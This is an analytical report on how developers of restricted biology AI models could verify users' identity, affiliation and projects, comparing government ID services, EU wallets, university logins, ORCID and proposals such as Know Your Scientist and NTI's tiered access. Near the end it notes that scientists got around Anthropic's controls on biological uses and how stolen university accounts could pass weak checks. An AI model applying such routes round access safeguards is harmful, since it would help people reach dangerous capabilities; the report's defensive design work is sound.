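People can also have their identity checked in person at thousands of post offices, according to the GSA. This should help people who can't complete the process on a phone, but not researchers abroad.

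Once Login.gov has verified somebody's identity, other agencies can reuse the result. The GSA bases its price on a five-year "credential lifecycle" and in effect splits the cost among the agencies involved. A check from a few years ago is usually good enough to confirm a legal name, but it would be an unreliable record of where a postdoc currently works.

Login.gov accepts federal, state, local and territorial governments as partners, but companies and non-profit organisations are not currently eligible, according to its partnership page. So if Maria Okafor, the American postdoc, proves her identity to Login.gov for NIH, she will have to prove it again to an AI company.

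According to its *Fact sheet*, Login.gov is exploring whether it could accept identities that commercial services have already verified, which would spare users a second check. This would help Okafor if she started with a commercial service and then needed a government one, but apparently not the other way round.

A government agency could in principle get around the restriction by running its own register of approved biologists. It would use Login.gov to identify applicants, review their work and tell AI developers whom it had approved. The idea is plausible because Anthropic already runs its programme for life scientists in partnership with the US government. But the agency would have to confirm that its agreement with Login.gov allowed this, and it would take on the harder job of deciding who should have access.

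### ID.me

Of the two American services, ID.me is a more realistic option for a developer than Login.gov, because it is a business and can serve customers outside government. NIH already accepts both, and it accepts ID.me for some researchers without American documents.

NIH's acceptance doesn't mean that every ID.me account meets IAL2. A developer would need a contract specifying the assurance level, the documents ID.me accepts from each country and the information it passes on. ID.me would then be doing much the same job as Persona, which Anthropic already uses. It would mainly help researchers who had already verified themselves for NIH, if ID.me let them reuse the result.

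### How the EU wallet works

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a phone app for proving who you are, signing documents and showing official records. Each member state has to offer its citizens and residents at least one wallet, which the other states have to recognise, so there won't be a single European app. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), explains that each country builds on its existing electronic identity system. Using a wallet is voluntary and generally free.

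Enrolment in digital identity wallets differs by country. In Italy, people activate the wallet with an electronic identity card or with SPID, a national login with 41.5 million registered users. Someone who activates it with SPID may be relying on an identity check from years ago. The European Commission has adopted reference standards for enrolling people remotely.

After enrolment, the state's issuer puts the person's identity data in the wallet and ties the data cryptographically to that wallet. Copying the data to another phone shouldn't be enough to impersonate the holder, but the holder could still unlock their own phone and hand it to someone else.

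The EU grades electronic identities on its own scale. Slides from a Nordic country's Agency for Digital Government (2026) list the top level of that scale, "high", as a requirement for using the wallet across borders. According to the slides, Nordic and Baltic countries have different wallet designs and identity systems, which implies different certification schemes. A developer should compare the actual checks before equating "high" with one of NIST's levels.

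### How many countries have a working wallet

EU member states have until 24 December 2026 to deliver a digital identity wallet, and almost all of them will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that three of the 27 countries had delivered one. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker kept by the software vendor iGrant.io, showed the same number on 26 October.

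Denmark, France and Italy were still waiting to complete the EU's notification process, and the Danish app lacked some of the functions of a full wallet. Of the other 24 member states, six were running public pilots and 18 had got no further than closed pilots.

On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported a gloomier prediction from Gatis Ozols, the Latvian official responsible for digital transformation, that practically no country would be ready. The difference seems to depend on what counts as ready. People in three countries can install an app, but other countries don't have to treat it as an EU wallet until it is officially approved. The rules for that approval are late too. In April, ENISA was still asking for comments on a draft certification scheme (*EUDI Wallet*), and in December Ozols said the Commission was still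 working on the requirements.

Wallet launch dates in other countries vary a lot. *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (Liang, 2026) reports that Germany will launch its wallet on 2 January 2027 with about 40 partners. *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reports that Romania will launch an app in September, though the tracker still listed the country as a closed pilot.

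| Country | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Denmark | App verifies age and identity, but isn't yet a full wallet |
| France | App in public use, EU notification pending |
| Italy | App in public use, EU notification pending |
| Germany | Public pilot; launch due on 2 January 2027 |
| Poland | Existing state app has nearly 10 million users; government promised to add wallet functions by the end of the year |
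| Sweden | First version due on a test platform in December |
| Latvia | Launch expected in the first half of 2027 |
| Estonia | Tender opened in May; agreeing a contract could take about a year |

The apps also have trouble working with one another. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that 74% of 570 compatibility tests between participants' systems succeeded, but only 44% of 101 tests against the open-source model version of the wallet did. Fewer than a quarter of member states took part with a wallet app, and those were probably among the better prepared. The Luxembourg government (2025) similarly concluded from POTENTIAL, a large European pilot, that wallets can work across borders, but not yet reliably.

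These figures measure whether the software works together, not how often an impostor gets a wallet or a genuine applicant fails to get one.

Developers can't rely on the wallet as the only way to verify European scientists in 2027. They could offer it to users in the first few countries, alongside an ordinary passport check.

### Registering to accept the wallet

Unlike Login.gov, the EU wallet is open to private companies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025), which applies from 24 December 2026, sets out how they register. A company registers in the member state where it is established, and wallets from every other member state should then recognise it.

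The rules don't limit registration to banks or other regulated businesses. They are written for companies with an establishment in the EU, so an American developer would probably register through a European subsidiary. It could also use an intermediary to handle the technical connection, but the register has to show this.

The annex to the regulation, reproduced in iGrant.io's *EUDI Wallet*, lists what companies must declare. The examples in the next table are invented.

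| Information | Possible entry for a restricted biology model |
|---|---|
| Official name and identifier | The subsidiary's name and business registration number |
| Contact details | Office address and a support email address |
| Type of service | AI model for biological research |
| Intended use | Identifying applicants before giving them access |
| Data requested for that use | First name, surname and date of birth |
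| Public body | No |
| Role | Service provider |
| Intermediary | None |

The registrar checks the information in a company's application against official records and must reject the application if it can't verify the information. An approved company gets an access certificate, which its software shows to a user's digital identity wallet to prove which company is requesting data. Countries may also issue a second certificate listing the data the company has registered to request, so the wallet can warn the user if the company asks for anything else.

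A developer therefore has to decide in advance which data to request. If it registers to request names and later needs diplomas too, it has to update its entry before requesting them. A registrar can suspend a company that requests more than it registered, sometimes without notice, but the registrar has to weigh the disruption this would cause. A suspended developer could not verify new users through the wallet until it resolved the problem.

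Anyone will be able to search the registers without logging in. Biologists could look up what each AI company asks for and why, which is more than they can learn from some of the companies' own pages today.

None of this is available everywhere yet. RIA expects a basic version of Estonia's register in late 2026 or early 2027, and companies can't apply there until it is finished.

A developer will also need to know which wallet apps are genuine. According to GÉANT, the Commission will publish a machine-readable list of notified wallets, and countries must report promptly when they suspend or revoke one. eduGAIN's metadata does a similar job for university servers.

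Public services that require electronic identification must accept the wallet from the end of 2026, and some private ones must do so from the end of 2027. RIA gives banking, telecommunications, healthcare, energy, transport and education as examples of private sectors that might have to comply. AI companies aren't among them, so developers can probably choose whether to accept the wallet. Universities may have to accept it, and they could then use it to check the identities of staff such as Elena. For some universities, this might be an easier way to reach the REFEDS "high" level than training personnel officers to inspect passports.

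### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

Paper documents reveal more than a check requires. If Elena shows her identity card to prove her age, the person looking at it also learns her full name and date of birth. The wallet should let her share only what a service needs, which engineers call selective disclosure. She could prove only that she is over 18, or show that she has a doctorate without revealing her address. The developer must still be able to confirm that the issuer vouched for the fact she shares, without seeing the others.

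Sharing only selected facts protects privacy, but it can withhold what a developer needs from a legal identity. Confirming only that a user is over 18 doesn't help with attribution or sanctions screening. When a developer receives two separate facts, it also needs to know that they concern the same person. If one person's phone showed a doctorate and another's showed a name, the developer would need to detect that they came from different wallets.

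The European Commission states in a recital, the explanatory part of the regulation, that companies accepting the EU digital identity wallet may not refuse pseudonyms unless EU or national law requires them to identify the user. Banks usually have such a legal duty, but an AI company that wants to identify people asking about viruses as a precaution may not, so it might have to accept pseudonyms.

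The recital makes no exception for dangerous services. A developer could argue that it has strong security reasons to want a name, but under the relevant wording, what matters is whether the law requires one. The safest course would be to get legal advice before building anything and to keep a separate passport check for features where a name is essential. A government that wanted AI companies to use the wallet for this purpose could pass a law requiring them to identify users of the riskiest biology features.

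If Elena used the same pseudonym each time she returned, the developer could still close her account. But to enforce a limit of one account per person, the developer would need an identifier that she couldn't replace by making a new pseudonym, and privacy campaigners have objected to lasting identifiers. The digital rights group epicenter.works criticised a draft EU act for making them available to companies that had no legal duty to identify their customers. It feared that the identifiers would spread to businesses that profit from tracking people. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports that digital rights groups have also warned more broadly that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

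An identifier that would let the developer of a biology model keep out a banned user would also let the developer link every question asked by a user who has done nothing wrong.

A person might have more than one unique identifier across Europe. A French citizen living in Italy could qualify for a French wallet as a citizen and an Italian one as a resident. The developer might have to compare names and dates of birth to notice that both wallets belonged to the same person.

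### Diplomas and jobs in the wallet

The wallet could eventually carry evidence that distinguishes Elena from Marco, because it can hold statements from organisations other than the state. Latvia plans for it to hold education records as well as identity cards and driving licences. According to GÉANT, a university must join its country's register before it can issue diplomas to wallets or use wallets to verify students. In 2025, GÉANT also worked on making wallets accessible and on verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements that people keep and show themselves.

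A digitally signed diploma would be much harder to fake than a scanned one. Graduates could also send it to the developer without using their university's login server, which would help those whose universities don't belong to eduGAIN. But a diploma only records past study. Elena's 2009 doctorate doesn't show that she still does research, and Marco might have earned a biology degree before he started working in kitchens.

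A statement of employment would be more useful if the employer kept it up to date. It could help scientists at drug companies, most of whom have no academic login. The developer would still have to decide which employers to trust. The EU rules distinguish "qualified" issuers from other issuers. Registrars can look up qualified issuers on national trusted lists, and countries check some of the others through their own procedures.

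The wallet also doesn't improve the information that issuers put into it. If Elena's university described her as "staff", her phone would hold the same uninformative word that the university now sends when she logs in. A developer would learn more from a statement that she had completed biosafety training or that a committee had approved her project, but a university would have to decide to issue one.

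### GOV.UK One Login

The EU's requirement to issue a wallet that European services recognise doesn't apply to Britain. Britain's Government Digital Service is building a GOV.UK Wallet to go with GOV.UK One Login, the government's login service. In March 2026 Britain had no plans to join the EU scheme, although it was monitoring compatibility.

A developer shouldn't assume that it can accept One Login just because many British people have an account. As the American example shows, a government can run a very large identity service without letting companies use it. Until a developer has written permission and knows which level of identity check each account has passed, it could identify scientists at British universities and companies more dependably by checking passports itself.

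### Scientists whom government services miss

A government identity service works best for people who live in the country that runs it. Login.gov's identity checks at post offices don't help a virologist in Nairobi, and she probably won't qualify for an EU wallet unless she moves to an EU country. A Brazilian postdoc in Milan might get an Italian wallet as a resident, but she would need to check whether she could keep it after returning to Brazil.

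Some countries outside the EU are building compatible apps. Norway and Iceland have until December 2027 to introduce the wallet, and Ukraine and Moldova are running closed pilots. The Luxembourg government said that Ukraine and the smaller member states would need continued help to keep pace. Most of the world's scientists won't have such an app for the foreseeable future, so a developer that serves them will need to accept ordinary passports.

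Passport checks make errors, and the average error rate can hide large differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 2,000 people apply to use a biology model, of whom 1,990 are honest and ten are impostors. The check catches nine of the impostors. It wrongly rejects 35 of the 1,750 honest applicants with familiar local documents (2%) and 24 of the 240 with foreign documents (10%), for an average of about 3%.

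These numbers are invented, but they illustrate two problems a developer should expect. The overall rate of wrongful rejection, about 3%, sounds tolerable but obscures that foreigners fail five times as often. Of the 68 people who fail, 59 are honest, so a failed check is weak evidence of fraud.

A developer should therefore ask its supplier for separate error rates by document type and demographic group, since face matching may also work less well for some people than others. The developer should also let people who fail verify their identity another way, such as with a second document or an appointment with staff. A staff member would need only a couple of weeks to speak to all 68 people who failed.

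## Proposals to have universities vouch for users of biological AI

A passport doesn't show whether its holder is a virologist, but the holder's university could confirm this to an AI developer in one phone call. Two proposals from early 2026 would make more use of what universities know. *Know Your Scientist*, by Feldman and colleagues, proposes that universities vet their own researchers and take responsibility for them. Its title is adapted from the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would leave the vetting to developers and make it stricter for more dangerous tools.

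American universities have people who could vouch for a biologist, but they would need a new agreement and a new procedure to do it. InCommon's contract doesn't make a university responsible for what its users do, and campus biosafety committees don't have to review work done only on a computer.

Both proposals are mainly about specialised tools, such as models that design proteins. Much of their reasoning also applies to the restricted biology features of general models like Claude.

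### Applying through a university

Under *Know Your Scientist*, Maria Okafor, the virology postdoc, would apply to the host (the company or laboratory that runs the model) through her university. The university would confirm who she is, what her role is and what she wants the model for, and would take responsibility if she misused it. The host would keep a list of institutions it trusts to do this, and scientists elsewhere would need a listed institution to sponsor them.

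The host would still screen the model's outputs for dangerous sequences and watch for use that didn't fit Okafor's stated research. But it would mostly have to assess institutions, and there are far fewer institutions than researchers.

Feldman and colleagues say hosts could start immediately by changing their terms of service, because the institutional infrastructure already exists and no new law is needed. One precedent they cite is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. Laboratories register with the programme, appoint a responsible official and control who can use the pathogens and toxins.

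That precedent shows that institutions can manage access to dangerous things with the federal government's help. Federal law bars certain people from access, and the Department of Justice carries out security risk assessments that inform each institution's decisions. A university that vouched for a user under a company's terms of service would have no such assessment to consult. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that funders such as NIH could require universities to vet users as a condition of grants, and that a federal body could help vet people who want the riskiest models. Either of these stronger versions would take longer to set up than a change to the terms of service.

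The plan also resembles banking less than the name suggests. A bank checks its own customers, but this plan leaves much of the checking to the customer's employer. The employer has a reason to approve its scientists because it wants them to have the best tools.

Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, and that a genuine researcher could misuse a model slowly enough to avoid notice. They leave the specific criteria for trusting an institution to each host, which is a large gap because the host's list determines which institutions can vouch for users.

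### The NTI framework's four risk levels

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes checks that vary with the tool and with how people access it. Carter and Butchello developed it for NTI through interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts, followed by a workshop in September 2025.

A tool's risk level depends mostly on how much it could help someone make a harmful pathogen or toxin. The level can rise if the model is built on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or makes predictions that work across many organisms.

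| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it as a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
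| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experimental data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

When the developer hosts a model, the required check is one step lower because the developer keeps control of the model. The next table shows the checks each kind of user would have to pass, with each row adding to the one above.

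| Kind of user | Suggested checks |
|---|---|
| Identifiable and legitimate | An automated check of an email address or phone number, and a check for a link to a relevant institution or group |
| With a reason to access the tool | A phone or video call, or a government identity document; evidence of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications, an ORCID record or an employer with a relevant mission; training on preventing misuse, if available |
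| With a specific project | Project plans, supported by evidence such as grant documents, institutional oversight or a colleague who knows about the project |

Suppose Okafor wants a level 4 model trained on influenza genomes. If she uses it on the developer's servers, a video call and her publications might be enough to verify her. If she wants to download it, the developer would also look at her grant and perhaps ring her supervisor. The licence should then forbid her to share the model.

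Users of hosted models never have to pass the project check, even at level 4. The checks for users "with a reason" mostly establish who Okafor is and whether she is a scientist, and reveal little about her reason. These requirements may be too lenient for the strongest general models, which can help with many stages of a project rather than make only one kind of prediction. Anthropic's high-risk grants, which reportedly cover one project each, are stricter.

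Carter and Butchello based their checks on those used by companies that make DNA to order. When a customer orders a sequence resembling part of a pathogen or toxin, these companies often ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The framework doesn't include this approval even at its highest level, because an AI tool supplies a design and not the physical material.

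A university therefore has a smaller role here than in *Know Your Scientist*. It might supply an email address, a letter or a colleague who can be reached by phone, but it doesn't accept responsibility for what Okafor does. Universities would find this easier to agree to. The developer would have to do more of the work, though many developers of biological tools are small academic laboratories.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, argues that such laboratories have little incentive to take this on. Promotion committees have only recently started to give credit for openly released software, and most wouldn't value a restricted release the same way. Hosting a model also costs money for as long as people use it. Carter and Butchello accept that many developers will lack the staff, and want funders to pay for shared platforms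 that host tools and check users. A month after the framework came out, Yassif wrote on NTI's website that the organisation would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a demonstration platform.

### What InCommon's contract commits a university to

When Okafor logs in through her university, the developer learns that she has an account and perhaps that she is "staff". If the university vouched for her, someone there would have reviewed her and her project, and the university would have accepted consequences for getting it wrong. Feldman and colleagues don't claim that a login provides this review and accountability, but a developer might hope that universities accepted some responsibility for their users when they joined InCommon.

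Universities have accepted very little responsibility for what their users do. InCommon's participation agreement (2023) makes each member "responsible for the actions of all IdPs" (identity providers) that it registers. An AI developer would therefore have grounds for complaint if a university's server described a stranger as a member of staff. But this clause wouldn't make the university responsible if the server correctly described a user who then asked the model how to make a virus more dangerous.

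Members must also follow InCommon's *Baseline Expectations for Trust in Federation* (2020). A university has to run its login server with the authority of the whole organisation, trust the server enough to use it for its own systems, follow accepted security practices and publish accurate contact details. The rules don't cover reviewing a user's work. The harshest penalty InCommon describes is removing a server from the federation's list, which could stop everyone at the university from logging in to outside services. This gives the university a strong incentive to run its server properly, but doesn't affect how well it chooses its biologists.

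The agreement wouldn't help a developer recover much money either. InCommon limits its liability to one year's membership fee, except for direct damage that it causes wilfully. The agreement gives rights only to InCommon and the member that signs it, so a developer probably couldn't use a university's agreement to sue that university. The developer and the university could use InCommon's dispute process if they failed to settle the matter themselves.

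Every member must carry at least $3 million of liability insurance per incident for claims arising from participation in the federation. An insurer might well argue that this doesn't cover misuse of a biology model. Commercial members, unlike universities, must also cover InCommon's and Internet2's losses from claims related to their participation. An AI company that joined could therefore take on more liability than the universities whose users it was trying to check.

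A developer would struggle to negotiate better terms with InCommon, which tells prospective members that it can't make significant legal changes for some of them and that asking other members to carry undue burdens is unacceptable. A developer that wants universities to take responsibility for their users needs a separate contract with each one. OpenAI's terms for biology customers already do part of this. Feldman and colleagues are therefore right that vouching doesn't require a new law, but a developer can't get it just by accepting campus logins.

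### Which campus office could review the project

Neither the IT staff who run the login server nor the personnel office can judge an influenza project. The head of Okafor's group can, but the group benefits if Okafor gets access to the model.

Biosafety committees already review research with viruses, and biosafety officers sign approvals for some DNA orders, so asking them to vouch for users of an AI model seems reasonable. But these committees review physical work. The existing NIH rules cover research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, roughly DNA and RNA that scientists have made or recombined.

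NIH proposed broader rules on 19 August 2026 in its *Request for Comment* (2026). These would add natural pathogens that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions, but would still cover only biomedical research "in laboratory settings". If Okafor used a model to design altered surface proteins and never made them, neither the existing nor the proposed rules would require the committee to look at her project. If she decided to make them, the committee would review the laboratory work, perhaps months after the model had helped with the design.

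A developer can still check the minutes of these committees' meetings. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the committees must publish minutes for every meeting held since June 2025. The minutes might confirm that Okafor's group has approval to work with influenza in the laboratory, which would make her request for a virology model more credible.

A vouching scheme could also copy two ideas from the draft rules (NIH, 2026). First, an official authorized to act for the institution would sign a written assurance that the institution will follow the rules. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. Second, committees could let one or a few members approve certain kinds of lower-risk research. A university could similarly have a senior official sign for its vetting procedure once, then let one or two biologists handle routine requests for access to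 a model.

An institutional review entity may suit the job better. On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued a policy that bans federal funding for research likely to make pathogens more dangerous in certain ways. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up one of these entities, a panel of at least five people with enough expertise to recognise such research. Members must have no conflict of interest in the projects they review, which would bar the head of Okafor's group from reviewing Okafor's projects.

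The policy also requires an official at the institution to certify that funding applications are accurate. After a violation, the institution can lose its current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Of the arrangements on American campuses described here, this comes closest to an institution vouching for a project and accepting the consequences.

Even so, the panel might never see Okafor's request. The policy applies when scientists plan to make or modify a dangerous agent that they designed on a computer. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* gives the same interpretation. The policy's definition of life sciences research does include bioinformatics, so Okafor's supervisor may still have to consider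 whether a computational project falls under the ban, which is a much lighter check than a review by five experts.

A university could extend the panel's work to AI models. The personnel office would confirm Okafor's job, her supervisor would confirm her role in the project, and the panel would consider what the model might help her do. Some universities have already started setting up their panels. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page, for instance, gives an email address for questions about the policy. But many of these panels will be new in 2027 and will have government work to finish first. Somebody would also have to pay for the extra reviews and decide what counts as an acceptable project.

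### Scientists outside large institutions

Any scheme that relies on institutions favours members of well-known ones. Carter and Butchello call equitable access a central concern among their interviewees. Common tests of legitimacy tend to disadvantage newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South.

A list of trusted institutions could make this worse, because a cautious host has reason to distrust institutions it has never heard of. To a company in California, a two-year-old virology institute in Kampala could look much like a front set up by a hostile state. Both might have a new website, few publications and staff whom nobody at the company knows.

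Feldman and colleagues reply that people with no institution have little need for these tools, which is probably true of most hobbyists. The argument is less convincing for an experienced virologist between jobs, or for two scientists who have just started a company. They also propose that trusted institutions sponsor outsiders who have a real need.

Suppose a virologist in Nairobi collaborates with Okafor's group, but her institute isn't on the host's list. Okafor's university could sponsor her. It would then be responsible for someone it doesn't employ and can't easily supervise, and it might not hear if she left her institute. If she misused the model, the university's main sanction would be to end the sponsorship. A university lawyer might accept this arrangement for a partner on a joint grant but would have little reason to accept it for a stranger. Sponsorship would therefore mostly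 help scientists who already have contacts at a large university.

Start-ups might also have to show confidential plans to a university whose own scientists work on competing drugs. If the university asked for less detail, it would not understand the project it was vouching for.

Carter and Butchello prefer flexible criteria that let a user without the usual evidence offer a reasonable explanation. One of their interviewees wanted a person to judge such cases instead of software, but human judgement takes staff time, and two reviewers may reach different decisions about the same explanation. Hosting the model also helps poorer institutions, because users face less checking and don't need their own powerful computers.

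Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One interviewee said that researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying, and another participant warned that foreign users might avoid a platform run by the US government. Applying through an employer could add to that fear, because the employer would also learn what the scientist wanted to ask the AI.

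A research funder could sometimes vouch for people in place of a university. Carter and Butchello suggest building platforms around a shared funder or collaboration, so that membership counts as evidence of legitimacy. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. A funder has usually read the scientist's research plan and can stop paying if something goes wrong, so it has more control than a university would over an outsider it sponsored. The virologist in Nairobi could qualify this way without knowing anyone in Okafor's group, but only if she had already won a grant.

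## How the systems compare and what they establish together

An AI developer that wants to know all five facts about a scientific user has to combine sources, because each existing login or register covers only some of them and an employer can vouch only for what it has checked. The table compares the systems on six questions.

| System | Who makes the statement | What it covers | How the issuer checked | How fresh it is | Whom it leaves out | Can an AI company use it? |
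|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University login (InCommon, eduGAIN) | University | Broad affiliation, often a name | Its own records; identity checks vary | Each login | Independents, most company scientists, many universities | Yes, but universities choose what to send |
| InAcademia | GÉANT, from the university's reply | Yes or no on affiliation | As for a university login | Each check | As above, plus the US and Britain | Perhaps; federations must agree |
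| CILogon | University of Illinois, passing on a university's reply | Stable identifier, sometimes name and affiliation | As for a university login | Can include old values | Google users get in, but without an affiliation | Yes, for a fee |
| MyAccessID | GÉANT | Permanent identifier, typed name, affiliation | Often just an email check | Affiliation up to 12 months old | Some company users | Probably not |
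| ORCID | Researcher, employer, publisher or funder | Jobs, papers, grants | Varies by entry | Varies by entry | New researchers and others with no confirmed entries | Yes |
| GA4GH passport | Mostly data access committees | Permission to use a dataset, sometimes researcher status | Project review or a university record | Hours to a year | People who don't use controlled human data | The format, yes; NIH's visas, almost certainly not |
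| Login.gov | US government | Legal identity | Documents, with a face match or a post office visit | Can be years old | Most researchers abroad | No |
| EU wallet | Member state | Legal identity | National identity system | Depends on enrolment | Most people outside the EU and, for now, inside it | Yes, but it may have to accept pseudonyms |
| Commercial document check | Checking company | Legal identity | Passport or similar, often with a selfie | Day of the check | People with missing or unfamiliar documents | Yes |
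| Employer's word under contract | University or company | Whatever the contract names | Supervisor, personnel office or review panel | As the contract requires | Independents and unknown institutions | Yes, one contract at a time |

Most developers can rule out half of these systems for now. Login.gov doesn't accept companies, GÉANT built MyAccessID for research infrastructures, and few Europeans have a digital identity wallet yet. InAcademia doesn't cover the two countries where many of an American developer's customers work, and few biologists have a visa that the developer could read. The remaining options are university logins (directly or through CILogon), ORCID, document checks and contracts with employers.

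The choice among these depends on which fact the developer is missing:

| Source | Identity | Account control | Affiliation | Researcher standing | Project approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University login | With a "high" code | Yes, best with two factors | Yes | No | No |
| ORCID | No | Weakly | Sometimes | Often, for established scientists | No |
| Document check | Yes | On the day | No | No | No |
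| Employer's word | If it has checked | No | Yes | Yes | If somebody reviews the project |
| GA4GH passport | No name included | Through the login | Sometimes | Fairly well | For a dataset |

Project approval is the hardest to get. Existing bodies review projects for access to data, computing time or laboratory work. None of them routinely considers whether an AI model should help with a project, so a developer that needs to know has to ask someone else for a new review or do one itself.

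### Credentials that repeat one another

A developer could collect four credentials for Maria Okafor, the virology postdoc: a university login, a "yes" from a service like InAcademia, an ORCID email domain and a GA4GH visa recording her status as a researcher. The login, the "yes" and the visa may all rely on the university's directory, and the university also provided the email account that ORCID checked. If its personnel office forgot to record that she had left, all four could be wrong at once.

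Counting the organisations that checked something makes more sense than counting the credentials they produced. A passport check relies on a government, a university login on an employer, and three publisher-confirmed papers on some journals. Each of these can fail, but they will rarely fail for the same reason.

### Four applicants

Okafor is the easiest to verify. Her university reports high confidence in her identity, confirms that she logged in with two factors, and lists her as current staff. Her ORCID record has entries from publishers and a funder. The only thing she can't prove is that someone competent has approved her project.

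She still can't just sign up for the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, academic laboratories at American universities can apply for it through a Rosalind Academic Plan, which has its own verification requirements and is separate from the ChatGPT Edu subscription her university may already have. Joining a workspace doesn't automatically give her access to the model either.

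Lina Haddad is a second-year doctoral student who studies dengue in a country outside eduGAIN. Her passport proves her identity, and she can click an emailed link to show that she has a university mailbox. She has no papers yet. Her obstacle is affiliation, because the developer has no university login it can recheck next year to see whether she is still enrolled.

Haddad's best evidence would be confirmation from her supervisor, who has published on dengue for 20 years. There is a precedent for relying on a supervisor, since Anthropic already lets a verified principal investigator add laboratory members to its discounted plan. The developer should take the supervisor's address from a published paper, because an impostor could put a friend's address on the application form. That confirmation wouldn't get Haddad into the Rosalind Academic Plan, which is for American universities. Her university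 would need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI before it could request the model.

Ben Fisher works at an American biotech company with four employees. His passport and the two papers from his doctorate are fairly good evidence of his identity and standing. His company email address is weaker evidence of his affiliation, because the company runs the mail server and could give an address to anyone.

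His main problem is finding somebody to approve the project. The company's founder could do so, but the founder is also his boss and wants the drug to succeed. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts judge an institution by criteria such as its biosafety committee, its federally funded research and its past compliance. A two-year-old company might have none of these. It could still apply to OpenAI or Anthropic as an organisation, and could pay an outside biosafety expert to review the work.

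Ruth Ellery is a virologist who left a research institute last year and now works alone. She has a passport and 30 confirmed papers, which makes her standing stronger than Okafor's. But she has no employer, and both companies mainly take applications from organisations, so she may never reach the stage where anyone reads her publications. She can't prove a current affiliation, although a payroll clerk at Okafor's university could.

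Ellery could ask her old institute to sponsor her. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems unfair to Ellery, because the institute's lawyers might refuse simply to avoid liability for a former employee. A developer should ask why the institute refused before holding it against her.

### A calculation with a million accounts

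The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a developer accepts anyone with a university affiliation, and a million accounts qualify. If one in a thousand is compromised or misused, then

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 unsuitable accounts pass.

Most stolen accounts would be held by people who aren't planning an attack, such as spammers. But an attacker needs only one account, and might be able to buy it from one of them.

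Adding a document check with a live selfie that misses 5% of unsuitable users would leave 50 accounts, if its failures are independent of the affiliation check's failures. If users also need approval for a particular project, and reviewers wrongly approve 10% of the unsuitable applicants who reach them, five accounts would remain.

The two checks may not fail independently, so the correct calculation uses the share of users who get past the second check among those who got past the first. Suppose thieves control 800 of the 1,000 accounts, and the other 200 belong to genuine staff and students who misuse them. The selfie stops 95% of the thieves but none of the genuine holders, because their faces match their passports. Reviewers might catch 90% of the remaining thieves, since a thief may struggle to describe a virology project. They might catch only half of the genuine holders, some of whom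 are good scientists with plausible plans.

| Checks | Left if failures were independent | Thieves left | Genuine holders left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation only | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Plus document check | 50 | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Plus project approval | 5 | 4 | 100 | 104 |

The checks still remove about 90% of the unsuitable accounts, but they leave about 20 times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. Nearly all of the remaining accounts belong to people using their real identities, so a third identity check would remove very few of them.

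A badly chosen second proof would also stop fewer thieves. If the developer replaced the passport with an ORCID login, a thief who controlled somebody's university mailbox could often reset the ORCID password by email. If half the thieves managed this, 400 of the 800 stolen accounts would pass the second check instead of 40.

The genuine holders are a real problem, since the people in Anthropic's biological misuse cases of September 2026 were working scientists. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company said they had got around its controls, but it withheld their names and institutions partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do. Anthropic was unsure even though it could see how they had used Claude. A reviewer with a two-page proposal would have less information, so catching half may be optimistic.

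The table also assumes that everyone applies for a project grant. Most of the million account holders never would, and keeping their accounts out of the restricted model may be the biggest benefit of requiring a grant. If only 2,000 people hold one, somebody who steals a random university password has a 1 in 500 chance of getting in. An attacker who looks up which groups work on influenza and sends them phishing emails will succeed much more often, so grant holders need stronger login protection than other account holders.

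Checking everyone would also burden honest users. If the document check wrongly rejected 3% of the 999,000 suitable holders, it would turn away about 30,000 people to stop 760 thieves. The developer should ask for a passport only when someone requests a feature that justifies the check.

### Checks for low, medium and high-risk access

The sketch below is for a model that the developer runs on its own servers. Its top level is stricter than that of Carter and Butchello's scheme, which doesn't require a specific project for hosted tools. The last column shows which of the four applicants no longer qualify.

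| Risk | Example | Checks | Who gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Common laboratory protocols | Any one of: university login, work email, ORCID record with a confirmed entry | All four. A scientist with none of these has to write in and explain |
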